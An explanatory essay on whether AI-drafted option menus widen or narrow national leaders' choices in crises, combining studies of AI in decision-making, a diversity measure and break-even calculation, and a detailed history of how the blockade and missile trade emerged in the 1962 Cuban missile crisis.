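# Do AI-Generated Option Lists Widen or Narrow Leaders' Choices in a Crisis?

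## What is at issue when an AI lists a leader's options?

A head of government in an international crisis often has only hours to decide what to do, and chooses from a short written list that advisers provide. This list, called an option menu, might contain five possible actions, each with a paragraph on its drawbacks and risks. Diplomats, civil servants and military planners have traditionally written these menus. A language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to requests, can now draft one in seconds.

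An AI's list may widen a leader's choices, meaning that it leads the group to seriously consider a kind of option it would otherwise have missed or dropped. It may also narrow them by limiting everyone's thinking to what the AI happened to write down. The difference can affect how a crisis ends. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended with an American blockade and a trade of missiles. Either might have been missing from a poorer list than the one eventually used by ExComm, the group of advisers President Kennedy gathered for the crisis.

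### Who writes the menu

In the United States, officials several levels below the president start drafting the options. President Trump set out the current system in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). Policy coordination committees, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the National Security Council (NSC) staff, develop options and analyses. A committee of the departments' deputy heads checks that work, and a cabinet-level committee then develops options and recommendations for the president. If the departments' proposals fall short, the NSC staff must add options of their own so that the president sees "a sufficiently broad menu of operationally feasible options". Breadth and feasibility can conflict, because an option that no department has worked on will tend to look infeasible.

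Much of the choosing happens before a list of options reaches a leader. The Reagan Foundation's *How the White House Makes Policy* describes the process as a sorting mechanism and cites a report that, under President Obama, officials below cabinet level settled 95 per cent of key national-security decisions. The list that reaches the president can be very short. According to the American think tank CFR, Obama and his advisers discussed intelligence on 28 April 2011 that Osama bin Laden might be hiding in a compound in Pakistan. Obama could send in a raiding party, strike the compound, or hold off because the intelligence was uncertain. Most of the advisers favoured the raid.

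Actual practice can differ greatly from the formal structure. In Defense One's *The National Security Council is missing in action* (2026), a former chair of the National Intelligence Council recalled deputies' meetings where the State and Defense departments argued about the merits of using force. The Trump administration halved the NSC staff in May 2025, to about 150 people, and by this account the council has hardly met in its usual form since. The president still needs a list of options, which gives the smaller staff a reason to let AI draft it, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

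### What changes when a model writes it

Officials already have these tools. Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's portal for language models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal in August 2026, alongside Google's Gemini. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in its operation against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes another tool, which would supply targets faster.

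These are uses by staffs and commanders, not by a president deciding whether to fight at all. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) consider it imminent and inevitable that existing AI systems will play a more direct role in decisions to go to war, because other professions use such systems so widely and states fear falling behind.

A model can list options faster than a committee can, but their source may matter more. A committee's list comes out of an argument between departments with different knowledge and goals, while a model's list comes from a single source and is written in an even tone. The reader can ask the model what it left out, but the answer won't come from a dissenting deputy who has spent a career learning about the region.

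The order, grouping and wording of the entries, along with any preselected default, make up the menu's choice architecture, which also affects what people choose. A model that writes the menu sets this architecture too, whether or not anyone asked it to. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) studies how people pick among machine-made designs, which is far from foreign policy, but it draws on earlier research that found framing and ordering can sway choices in general.

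Missing options are harder to notice than badly ordered ones. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes the two problems in AI-assisted targeting. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, and the commander can only approve the single target on the screen. Training in scepticism may help with automation bias but does little against the triage trap, so Talbert wants military doctrine to require systems to display competing hypotheses and alternative targets, even if this slows decisions. His examples come from targeting and a training exercise, and he extends the point to crisis decisions by argument alone. The extension is plausible, though a president's advisers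 usually have more time than a pilot low on fuel, and more people who might remember the missing option.

AI can also shape a list of options before anyone starts writing it, by influencing problem formulation, the step in which a group decides what the problem is. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, relaying a CNN investigation of September 2026, reports that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report described its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when an analyst at special operations command found that AI had generated the report and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Once officials believe that a ship carries weapons parts, the obvious responses are to intercept it, board it or shadow it to port, and even a varied and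 well-written list of responses would have addressed the wrong problem.

### Two opposite predictions from one exercise

The case for widening and the case for narrowing both appear in a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, invented a crisis in which China blockades Taiwan and put it to a group of technology and regional experts. They wanted to know how AI would affect the speed of decisions, misperception, groupthink and the balance between agencies. During the exercise they offered the experts an imaginary AI assistant that could propose courses of action and explain their likely consequences. (A course of action, in military language, is one worked-out plan among those offered to a commander.)

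Chivvis and Kavanagh reason that such an assistant could help by suggesting unorthodox ideas, attacking the strategy the group prefers, or checking that the group has considered all the major alternatives. By adding options, it might also counter anchoring, a term they use loosely to mean fixating on the options presented first. In the strict sense, anchoring is the effect of a first number on later estimates, as when a high opening price raises what people think a house is worth. Evidence for that effect does not automatically apply to option lists, where the concern is that the first options seen will influence the search for others.

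This argument tacitly assumes that the AI's list arrives after the advisers have spoken, when it may weaken the influence of their opening proposals. If the list arrives before the meeting, its options become the opening proposals, and any anchoring favours them.

In the pessimistic prediction, a group that trusts the system too much may converge on its suggestions, especially when time is short, and the group's most experienced members may hold back their most original ideas. One of the experts compared having the AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh doubt that keeping a human in charge of the final decision would be enough to prevent this narrowing. They expect training and earlier experience with the tool to strongly influence whether it widens or narrows the group's choices, because people who have watched a system fail know better when to question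 its suggestions.

The experts treated the imaginary assistant more slowly and suspiciously than either prediction suggested. They immediately asked for more information about the underlying system, since they could not interpret its recommendations without knowing why it made them. They then wanted to weigh those recommendations against the advice of the human specialists in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow a decision down, because it produces more material to read and authenticate. An adversary's use of AI adds other doubts. Their scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could raise public pressure for a tough response before anyone exposed it. Delay may lose a government the initiative, but it may be worth accepting if the group considers courses of action it would otherwise have skipped.

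The study also considers who owns the tool, which could affect the range of options a leader sees. A system reflects the assumptions of whoever builds it, and the best-funded agencies will probably build the best systems. If the Defense Department owns the strongest one, defence may weigh more heavily in the decision, presumably because more of the listed options would be military. Erskine and Miller describe a messier arrangement, in which rival agencies each run their own AI and a leader in a crisis receives competing recommendations. Competing lists would widen the leader's choices only if they differed in substance, which is uncertain where several agencies license the same few commercial models.

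The Carnegie exercise was a structured conversation. Its AI assistant was hypothetical, so there were no lists to examine, and no comparison group worked through the crisis without it. The exercise identifies ways a list could help or harm, but it doesn't show which effects are stronger.

### Exploration and prescription

Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Security*, is more pessimistic, at least about nuclear crises. It starts from the distinction strategists have traditionally drawn between forecasting and foresight. Forecasting estimates how likely a near-term event is, while foresight explores what might happen, likely or not, so that planners are less unprepared for surprises. A generative system produces something that resembles both, a vivid and coherent story about the future with a probability attached.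 Planners who asked for possibilities may read the story as a prediction, and can then easily come to treat the response it implies as the thing to do, even though no one decided that the exercise should recommend a response.

He gives the example of a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 per cent chance that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa in the next four days. An intelligence officer objects that the Chinese movements could be a drill or a show of force, and another officer mentions that diplomatic channels are still open. The admiral in command replies that doubt is a luxury they do not have, and raises the alert level. Diplomacy is still an option in this story, but it has come to look irresponsible next to the 82 per cent forecast. China's own system then classifies the American alert as preparation for an attack, and the forecast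 begins to come true.

Johnson fears that repeated simulation will make improbable paths to nuclear war seem normal, that leaders will see hostile intent in ambiguous moves, and that feedback between the two sides will then escalate the crisis. His argument is theoretical. He developed the scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, and they illustrate how a failure might unfold but can't be used to estimate how often it would. He also allows that the same systems might support restraint under other institutions and designs.

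Others think much the same capability could widen leaders' choices. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay reports running structured simulations of nuclear crises hundreds of times under varying conditions. He thinks their value lies in mapping the routes a crisis might take rather than predicting which one it will take. Software that examines millions of scenarios, where a staff now examines a handful, could in his view give leaders "a far richer map of possibility space". Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a more guarded paper by researchers at William & Mary and the University of Birmingham, who value AI for its unemotional perspective and its help in deciphering motives, provided that humans keep the judgement.

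Johnson and Keay disagree less about what options an AI can list than about how a frightened reader will use the list. Johnson's argument on this question is stronger as far as it goes, because a list of options helps only a reader who still has the time and the will to consider more than one. But experiments on people can show how such readers behave better than scenarios can.

Narrowing a leader's options can also help. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, argues that AI could help commanders by limiting and ranking their courses of action. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a similar system for a person making a series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent assigns a value to every possible action, and the person chooses from a smaller set based on those values. Decisions improved with this system, but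 it requires a finite set of actions known in advance and an outcome that someone can score. A leader in a crisis has neither, and the best action may not be among those the AI evaluates.

### More options, or more kinds

Millions of scenarios may contain only a few kinds of option, where a kind is a class of actions that work in the same way. Suppose a model returns ten options for a crisis: eight air strikes of various sizes, one naval blockade and one offer of talks. All eight strikes work by destroying something. The blockade works by denying passage and leaving the next move to the other side, and the talks work by exchange. The list has ten entries but only three kinds, and even a count of three overstates its variety, because eight of the ten entries are air strikes.

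The effective number of options gives little credit to many versions of the same kind. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species, and political scientists use it to count parties. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the list that belong to each kind, then

effective number = 1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

For the ten options, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.66. Dividing 1 by 0.66 gives an effective number of about 1.5, so the leader has little more than one and a half options to choose from. The effective number would be 10 if all ten options were of different kinds, and 1 if they were all strikes. Adding ten more strikes to the original list would double its length but lower the effective number to about 1.2.

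Obama's three options of 2011 score 3 if a raid and a strike count as different kinds, and 1.8 if both count as "attack the compound." They are arguably different, because a raid can establish who was in the building and a strike may not. Since the score depends on how the analyst defines the kinds, a fair comparison of two lists requires defining them before anyone looks at the results. The measure also does not account for quality, so ten absurd options score 10 if each is of a different kind.

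### When a list helps: a break-even calculation

A list earns its place if it makes the group more likely to find the option that would have served best. The following calculation is this text's own illustration and comes from no study. Let *h* be the chance that the group finds the best option without help. Let *a* be the list's coverage, the chance that the list contains that option. Let *c* be the crowding out, the share of people's own ideas that is lost because they were given a list; psychologists have several explanations for why reading other people's ideas should have this effect. With a list, the chance that the group has the best option in front of it is

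*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h* × (1 − *c*)

The first term covers the cases in which the best option is on the page. In the remaining cases the group has to find it alone, and it now does so with the reduced chance *h* × (1 − *c*). The list helps if the total exceeds *h*, and rearranging gives the coverage it needs:

*a* > *h* × *c* ÷ (1 − *h* × (1 − *c*))

For a weak group with *h* = 0.3 and a crowding out of *c* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.18 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.20, so a list that contains the best option one time in four is worth having. For a stronger group with *h* = 0.6 and the same crowding out, the threshold is 0.36 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.47. The stronger group needs a much better list because it has more good ideas to lose.

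| Crowding out (*c*) | Coverage needed, weak group (*h* = 0.3) | Coverage needed, strong group (*h* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0 | any above 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Any coverage from the AI's list is a gain as long as people still come up with all the ideas they would have had without it, but if they stop thinking for themselves entirely, the list has to be better than what they would have come up with.

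The calculation assumes a single best option and does not count the time spent reading. It also does not cover what happens after that option is presented, when a group can still choose another.

Its most doubtful assumption is that whether the list contains the best option is independent of whether the group would have found it. The two probably go together, because an option that is obvious to experienced officials is likely to be common in the texts from which a model learned. Suppose the list contains the best option only when the group would have found it anyway. The chance with a list is then *a* + (*h* − *a*) × (1 − *c*), which equals *h* − *c* × (*h* − *a*). Since *a* cannot exceed *h* here, the result cannot exceed *h*, so the list cannot help. It does harm whenever there is crowding out and the list misses something the group would have caught.

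For the strong group, with *c* = 0.6, a list with a coverage of 0.5 raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.62 under independence and lowers it to 0.54 under complete overlap. A list with a coverage of only 0.4 would raise the chance to 0.64 if the list held the best option in exactly the cases where the group would have missed it.

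## Where did the blockade and the missile trade of 1962 come from?

The transcripts and minutes support only a little of the familiar story of the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy's advisers found a way out by inventing options that nobody had listed. In that story, they began with a choice between bombing Cuba and doing nothing, argued for several days, and came up with a blockade. When two contradictory letters then arrived from Moscow, they are also supposed to have had the idea of answering the first and ignoring the second.

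An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet medium-range missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. He kept the discovery secret until the 22nd, when he announced a naval blockade on television. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

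Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candour because nobody else in the room knew about them, except possibly Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general. The record is thinner for meetings that Kennedy missed. For meetings of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, historians have only notes taken in 1976 from transcripts that have apparently since been destroyed.

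### Five air strikes

On the morning of 17 October, Admiral Riley, the director of the Joint Staff, told the Chiefs what he had heard from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara about the previous evening's White House meeting. He listed five proposed courses of action, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*. Staff officers had worked through the night to estimate how many sorties (flights by single aircraft) each would need.

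| Course | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medium-range missiles and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | The same, plus MiG fighters and Il-28 bombers | 104 |
| III | The same, plus other air forces, anti-aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All significant military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | The same, plus tanks | 2,002 |

All five strikes work by destroying things from the air, so the effective number of options is 1, even though the largest strike is almost forty times the size of the smallest.

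The tape of that evening, in Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, shows that Kennedy's advisers considered more than bombing. McNamara had offered Kennedy three courses: a political approach to Castro, Khrushchev and the allies; a blockade combined with open surveillance; and military action of various sizes. After Kennedy left the room, McNamara proposed working out sortie counts for a series of target lists. He said he did not think these were reasonable alternatives and only wanted to give the president an order of magnitude. Then he left to get Riley started on the work. By the next morning, this exercise in measuring military action had become a list of five options, and the political approach and the blockade had dropped out.

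McNamara took the list back up to Kennedy on 18 October as a set of plans numbered I to V, the last of which now covered an invasion. Kennedy soon asked whether they were really talking about "III versus V". Counting invasion as a separate kind raises the effective number only to about 1.5. The sortie figures were also misleadingly low because they left out escorts, attacks on air defences and photography after the strike. The staff had to raise them substantially a few days later. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was furious that the low figures had already gone to the White House, and told the staff, "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen."

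### From a supplement to an alternative

Kennedy and his advisers discussed a blockade from the first morning. In the JFK Library's transcript of that morning's meeting, Taylor wanted to destroy the missiles by surprise and, at almost the same time, blockade the island so that no more could arrive. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested isolating Cuba by stopping allied ships and planes from going there, but without a forcible blockade for the moment. When Kennedy summed up, he included the blockade in the largest of three military options. He was sure about the smallest, a strike on the missile bases alone, saying, "We're certainly going to do number one."

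The blockade became a separate option that afternoon, when McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, outlined three courses of action. According to Naftali and Zelikow, the two men did this in the last forty minutes before the evening meeting. Their middle course was to stop further offensive weapons from reaching Cuba, watch the missiles already there, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. McNamara told Kennedy that this course had major defects. Kennedy did not take it up, and later listed his choices as a strike on the missiles, a wider strike and an invasion.

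McNamara tried again after the president left. Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how a blockade would work, and the group discussed having the navy search every ship, shoot at any that refused to stop, and remove any weapons it found. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, wondered whether this might involve the country more deeply than an air strike. McNamara admitted that the plan did not seem very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others".

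The parts of McNamara's proposal were familiar. Taylor had already proposed the blockade, Rusk had proposed announcing the surveillance, and a threat of retaliation was ordinary Cold War practice. McNamara's change was to ask whether the blockade could replace the air strike it was meant to support.

The blockade could easily have dropped out of consideration over the next day or so. On 17 October Taylor told the Chiefs that the only people considering it were those who thought striking the missile sites alone was not enough. But while Kennedy was away campaigning in Connecticut, his advisers went on arguing at the State Department. Late that night, as Naftali and Zelikow (2001) recount in *The Presidential Recordings*, Gilpatric and two State Department officials, Edwin Martin and Llewellyn Thompson, preferred a complete blockade with a declaration of war. Robert Kennedy closed the meeting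 with a list of five options: three air strikes, an invasion, and a political warning followed by a blockade. That list has an effective number of about 2.3. By about this time the blockade also had its own paper, headed "Option II—Blockade", which is listed along with a plan for a limited strike in *October 1962*, the Office of the Historian's catalogue of surviving documents.

The case for an attack grew stronger on the morning of 18 October. Analysts had found sites for a longer-range missile that could reach most of the United States, and the Chiefs now unanimously wanted an invasion. McNamara told Kennedy that any military action would have to be a full invasion. The blockade came up again when Bundy asked Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, what he would choose. Thompson wanted to combine it with a demand that the Soviets dismantle the missiles and a warning that the United States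 would destroy them if they became operational. He thought the Soviets were unlikely to challenge a blockade with a legal basis, whereas a strike would kill many Russians and all but force a Soviet response.

Kennedy raised the blockade's main weakness when he asked what it would do about the missiles already in Cuba. Robert Kennedy called it "a very slow death", and Ball doubted that Americans would wait patiently while the sites were finished. The president also changed the proposal. Thompson, Ball, Bundy and others thought a blockade required a declaration of war, but Kennedy answered that declaring war made no sense unless they meant to invade. Rusk suggested the Rio Treaty as another legal basis, since it allowed the Organization of American States to authorise force. Bundy later remarked that the president still had not fully grasped the need for a declaration. The blockade Kennedy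 announced four days later had the organisation's backing and no declaration of war.

After President Kennedy left, Bundy asked whether anyone wanted a blockade without a strike. Thompson, McNamara and Robert Kennedy each said they did. Around midnight the president dictated a note saying that opinion had switched from a first strike to a blockade.

The next morning, the Chiefs tried to reverse the move toward a blockade. General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich and would lead to war with the missiles still in place. Admiral George Anderson of the navy objected that it would give the Russians time to finish their work. On the tape, which Naftali and Zelikow transcribe, Kennedy kept returning to Berlin. He expected Khrushchev to retaliate there for an attack on Cuba, which might leave him with only nuclear weapons to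 respond with. He didn't think any of the alternatives was satisfactory.

### A blockade followed by what?

By Saturday 20 October most of the argument was about what should follow the blockade. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* record that a general just back from the State Department reported two courses: a limited blockade followed three days later by an air strike, and a limited blockade followed by negotiations. In the Pentagon one team reviewed a surprise attack and another reviewed the blockade. Admiral Anderson led the blockade team, although he had protested to McNamara that a blockade meant locking the barn door after the horse had gone.

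Two proposals for what should follow a blockade dated from the night of 17 October. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had proposed in a memorandum a blockade and a demand for the missiles' removal, with an air strike if Cuba refused. In another memorandum, Ball had argued that a blockade would lead to political pressure and perhaps to Castro's fall. Advisers divided over what should follow a blockade when the National Security Council met on the afternoon of the 20th. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that McNamara wanted to blockade and then negotiate, and opposed an ultimatum as too risky. McCone, the CIA director, wanted to bomb the missiles if the Soviets did not dismantle them within 72 hours. Robert Kennedy also wanted to wait only a short time before a strike. Thompson favoured a strike after the blockade, with enough warning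 for Russians to leave. Bundy, Taylor and the Chiefs still wanted to begin with the air strike.

Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike on the missiles within three days. He reasoned that if the blockade began on Sunday, he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether the Soviets had stopped work. He could leave the next step undecided, and people who disagreed about it could still accept the blockade. A list with the single entry "naval blockade" would have hidden the fact that a blockade leading to talks and one leading to bombing were different policies with the same first step.

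### The missiles in Turkey

The Jupiters came up on the first morning too, as a clue to Khrushchev's motives. Kennedy asked how many weapons the United States had in Turkey, and someone, probably McNamara, said about fifteen Jupiters. Rusk passed on McCone's theory that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn what it was like to live near enemy missiles. That evening Kennedy compared the Soviet move to the United States suddenly starting to put such missiles in Turkey, which he said would be very dangerous, and Bundy reminded him that the United States had done that.

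Two days later, on 18 October, Kennedy was considering the Turkish missiles as a possible offer. On that day's tape he imagined telling Khrushchev that "if you begin to pull them out, we'll take ours out of Turkey". A little later he said this was the only offer that would make sense as a way out for Khrushchev. Bundy thought it would be worth making even alongside a surprise attack. Rusk warned that openly trading Cuba for Turkey would be quite serious, although Washington had talked to the Turks a year earlier about removing the Jupiters for other reasons. After the president left, McNamara said the United States would lose at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy if it struck, and that the best outcome of a blockade would be an agreement to remove both sides' missiles.

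All this was nine days before Khrushchev demanded the trade. On 20 October Kennedy and his advisers argued about when to offer it. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to make the offer at once and to give up the American naval base at Guantánamo in Cuba as well. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up Guantánamo. He was willing to discuss the Jupiters if the Soviets raised them, but would not raise them first, and he asked an official to study how a withdrawal would affect NATO. The next day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he went further and said the United States could consider supporting a resolution to withdraw missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy if someone at the UN proposed one.

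Once the crisis was public, others could reach the same idea. On 25 October the columnist Walter Lippmann proposed dismantling the missiles in Cuba and Turkey together. Officials in Moscow may have taken the column for a hint from the White House, but the Soviet government had complained about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for years and probably did not need the column to think of them. Around the same time the State Department asked Raymond Hare, its ambassador in Turkey, how the Turks would react to such a deal, and he was sure they would object.

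### The argument of 27 October

In his first letter, on 26 October, Khrushchev suggested that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. That idea was not new either, since Kennedy had told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on the 18th that he had no intention of invading and would gladly have assured Khrushchev of it. But on the 27th, in a second letter, which was made public, Khrushchev also demanded the removal of the Jupiters. According to History News Network, Kennedy read the news report to his advisers, who insisted that Khrushchev had said no such thing. Kennedy guessed correctly that there was another letter.

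In *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy next asked how far the talks with the Turks had got. There had been no talks, only the inquiry to Hare. In the JFK Library's summary of the day, Kennedy recalls that he had asked days before about withdrawing the Jupiters, while Ball and Bundy object to a trade because they feared NATO members would see the United States sacrificing an ally's defence for its own safety. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show Kennedy still returning to the point that a trade would look fair to the rest of the world, which would make it hard to go to war after refusing one. The pressure grew that afternoon when news came that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba.

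That evening Kennedy's written reply took up the terms of the first letter. It also mentioned the second letter, and said that a settlement over Cuba would let the two sides work towards a wider arrangement on "other armaments". History News Network calls the usual story, that the advisers outwitted Khrushchev by pretending the second letter did not exist, a myth. More importantly, Kennedy answered the demand about Turkey separately. He met a smaller group in his office, where, as Bundy later recalled, Rusk proposed making no public deal but giving a private assurance that the Jupiters would go once the crisis was over. Robert Kennedy took this assurance to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the same evening, and most of ExComm did not know.

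Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this a hedged promise to withdraw the missiles later. The hedging let Kennedy tell NATO and Congress that there had been no trade. It also makes it hard to tell how much the promise influenced Khrushchev, who had other reasons to retreat, including fear that events in Cuba were slipping out of control.

According to Rusk, Kennedy had another way to make the trade if the private assurance failed. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that he had dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University. On a signal from Washington, Cordier would have passed it to the acting UN secretary-general, U Thant, who would have proposed the trade as his own. Kennedy could then have accepted a UN request instead of a Soviet demand. The evidence is Rusk's recollection 25 years later, but the plan closely resembles what Kennedy had said about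 a UN resolution on 21 October. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have given the signal, and Bernstein could not determine from the documents he examined what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out.

### Inventing an option and keeping one alive

Taking the outcome apart shows how little of it first appeared at the end.

| Part of the outcome | First appearance in these records | Origin |
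|---|---|---|
| Blockade to stop further missiles | 16 October, morning | Listed early, as an addition to a strike |
| Blockade in place of a strike | 16 October, evening | Recombined from pieces already on the table |
| Blockade without a declaration of war | 18 October | Kennedy's change to the advisers' plan |
| Promise not to invade Cuba | 18 October | Kennedy's remark to Gromyko, later Khrushchev's condition |
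| Removal of the Jupiters in exchange | 18 October | Kennedy's idea, later Khrushchev's demand |
| UN proposal as cover for a trade | 21 October | Kennedy's idea, worked up as a fallback on the 27th |
| Secret assurance, carried out later | 27 October | New in form, with the older trade inside it |

The table gives first appearances in the surviving records, and someone may well have had an idea earlier in an unrecorded conversation. Earlier origins would only strengthen the point that the group had discussed every main ingredient of the settlement by the third day. The group needed to avoid losing these options, since it had no need to invent a new kind in the last week. Kennedy passed over the blockade on the first evening, the staff's list of strikes left it out, and the news of the 18th nearly pushed it out of consideration. Most of his advisers would have been glad to drop the trade.

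A good list helps leaders find options by naming a move that nobody has considered. Keeping an option under consideration depends on someone who will raise it again after the leader has ignored it and plan how to carry it out. McNamara did this for the blockade on the evening of the 16th, and Thompson did it on the 18th. A written list can contribute, since an option with its own paper is harder to forget, but the list of five strikes was also in writing.

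Khrushchev's contribution was different. The Americans had already discussed among themselves the concession he asked for in his second letter, but from the letter they learned that he wanted it and had made it a condition of a settlement. They could not have learned that from a list drawn up in Washington on the 18th.

### Robert Kennedy's version

Much of the familiar story comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), published after his death. In it he supports McNamara's blockade and argues that a surprise attack on a small country would betray American traditions. The tape of 18 October confirms that he made the second argument. He asked what kind of country the United States would be and called such an attack "a hell of a burden to carry".

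The rest of the record is less flattering. On the 16th he wondered whether they should "get it over with, and take our losses", and whether sinking a ship could give them a pretext for war, as the loss of the American battleship *Maine* had in 1898. On the 20th, two days after supporting a blockade without a strike, he told the National Security Council that this was the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles. He seems to have been a hawk with moral doubts who gradually moved towards the blockade. Because the discussion changed his mind, he is a better witness to its value than the steadier figure in the book.

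The memoir is least reliable about the missiles in Turkey. In it, the president believes he had already ordered the Jupiters removed, whereas Bernstein holds him partly responsible for installing them. According to Naftali and Zelikow, the administration considered cancelling the deployment in 1961 but went ahead because it feared looking weak after Khrushchev's threats over Berlin. In the memoir, Robert Kennedy also tells Dobrynin that there could be no bargain, but that the missiles would probably be gone soon. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who edited the manuscript, admitted in 1989 that the diaries behind it had been more explicit about the deal and that he had toned them down. For twenty years, readers looking for lessons in the crisis had an account that left out half of the settlement.

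### How much did the discussion matter?

Historians disagree about how much ExComm's debates mattered compared with Kennedy's own judgment. Some think he settled on the blockade before the group did and used the later meetings to persuade his advisers. His midnight note of the 18th and his arguments with the Chiefs the next morning fit this view. After the meeting of the 20th, however, Taylor told the Chiefs that Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson had cast the decisive votes.

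The blockade and the trade probably had different origins. On the first day Kennedy wanted to bomb the missiles, so his unaided judgment would not have produced a blockade that week. His advisers supplied it, doing much of the work while he was out of the room. Kennedy himself raised the trade, asked for studies of it, and held on to it on October 27 against most of the people at the table. If the group had decided by majority that day, it would probably have refused the trade. Bernstein finds that Kennedy and some of his advisers were more flexible in private, from the early days, than either memoirists or critics had recognized.

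The group also had time, because almost nobody outside it knew about the missiles. On the 16th McNamara guessed that the secret would hold for about a week. Kennedy kept to his public schedule, and the White House planned to pass the meetings off as budget reviews. In *Thirteen Days* Robert Kennedy says that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been different and far more dangerous. The tapes support him on this point, since at the end of the first morning the president said he intended to launch an air strike.

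Secrecy limited whom Kennedy could consult. He wanted hardly anyone else at the State Department to know, and the United States could not sound out its allies. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent his reaction on 22 October. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Rusk found it comforting that Macmillan "had not thought of anything we hadn't thought of". This was weak reassurance, because Macmillan was reacting to a finished plan. The missile crews had also made progress during the week. On the first morning, McNamara had argued that an air strike made sense only before the missiles were operational. By the afternoon of the 20th, the CIA counted sixteen that could be fired within about eighteen hours of an order. The blockade became more appealing partly because an air strike was becoming less likely to succeed.

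## How wide are the menus that human advisers write?

An AI's list should be compared with the lists that leaders already get, and the five air-strike options of October 1962 suggest that those can be poor. Staffs have at other times narrowed the choice on purpose, though nobody seems to have meant the 1962 list to steer the president.

### The favoured option in the middle

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described the usual method in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). Officials who want a particular decision write several options, make all but one unacceptable, and put the acceptable one in the middle, where the reader will easily find it. He joked that the classic version would offer nuclear war, present policy or surrender. The method exploits a preference for middle options that experiments have also found in shoppers.

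Nixon worried more about getting no menu at all. According to The Harvard Crimson, he dreaded a single recommendation because he could only accept or reject it, and because it was often a compromise in which the agencies had hidden their disagreements. Under his system, each agency sent in its own recommendation, and Kissinger and his staff screened them. Nixon saw more options this way, but the power to leave one out passed from the agencies to Kissinger.

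President Obama faced something close to Kissinger's trick in the autumn of 2009, when he had to decide how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* reports that the military's request listed three choices: no more troops, described as a "high risk option", 40,000 more, or far more than 40,000. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, recommended 40,000. ABC News thought he must have known that the largest number was impossible, since the military was already stretched thin. The Intercept (2021) reports that he and other generals were pushing for 40,000 to 85,000 more troops.

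Some White House officials had expected a number between 10,000 and 40,000. A senior official said there had been no option of 25,000 because "it would have been too tempting," according to a New York Times passage reprinted by the Progressive Policy Institute.

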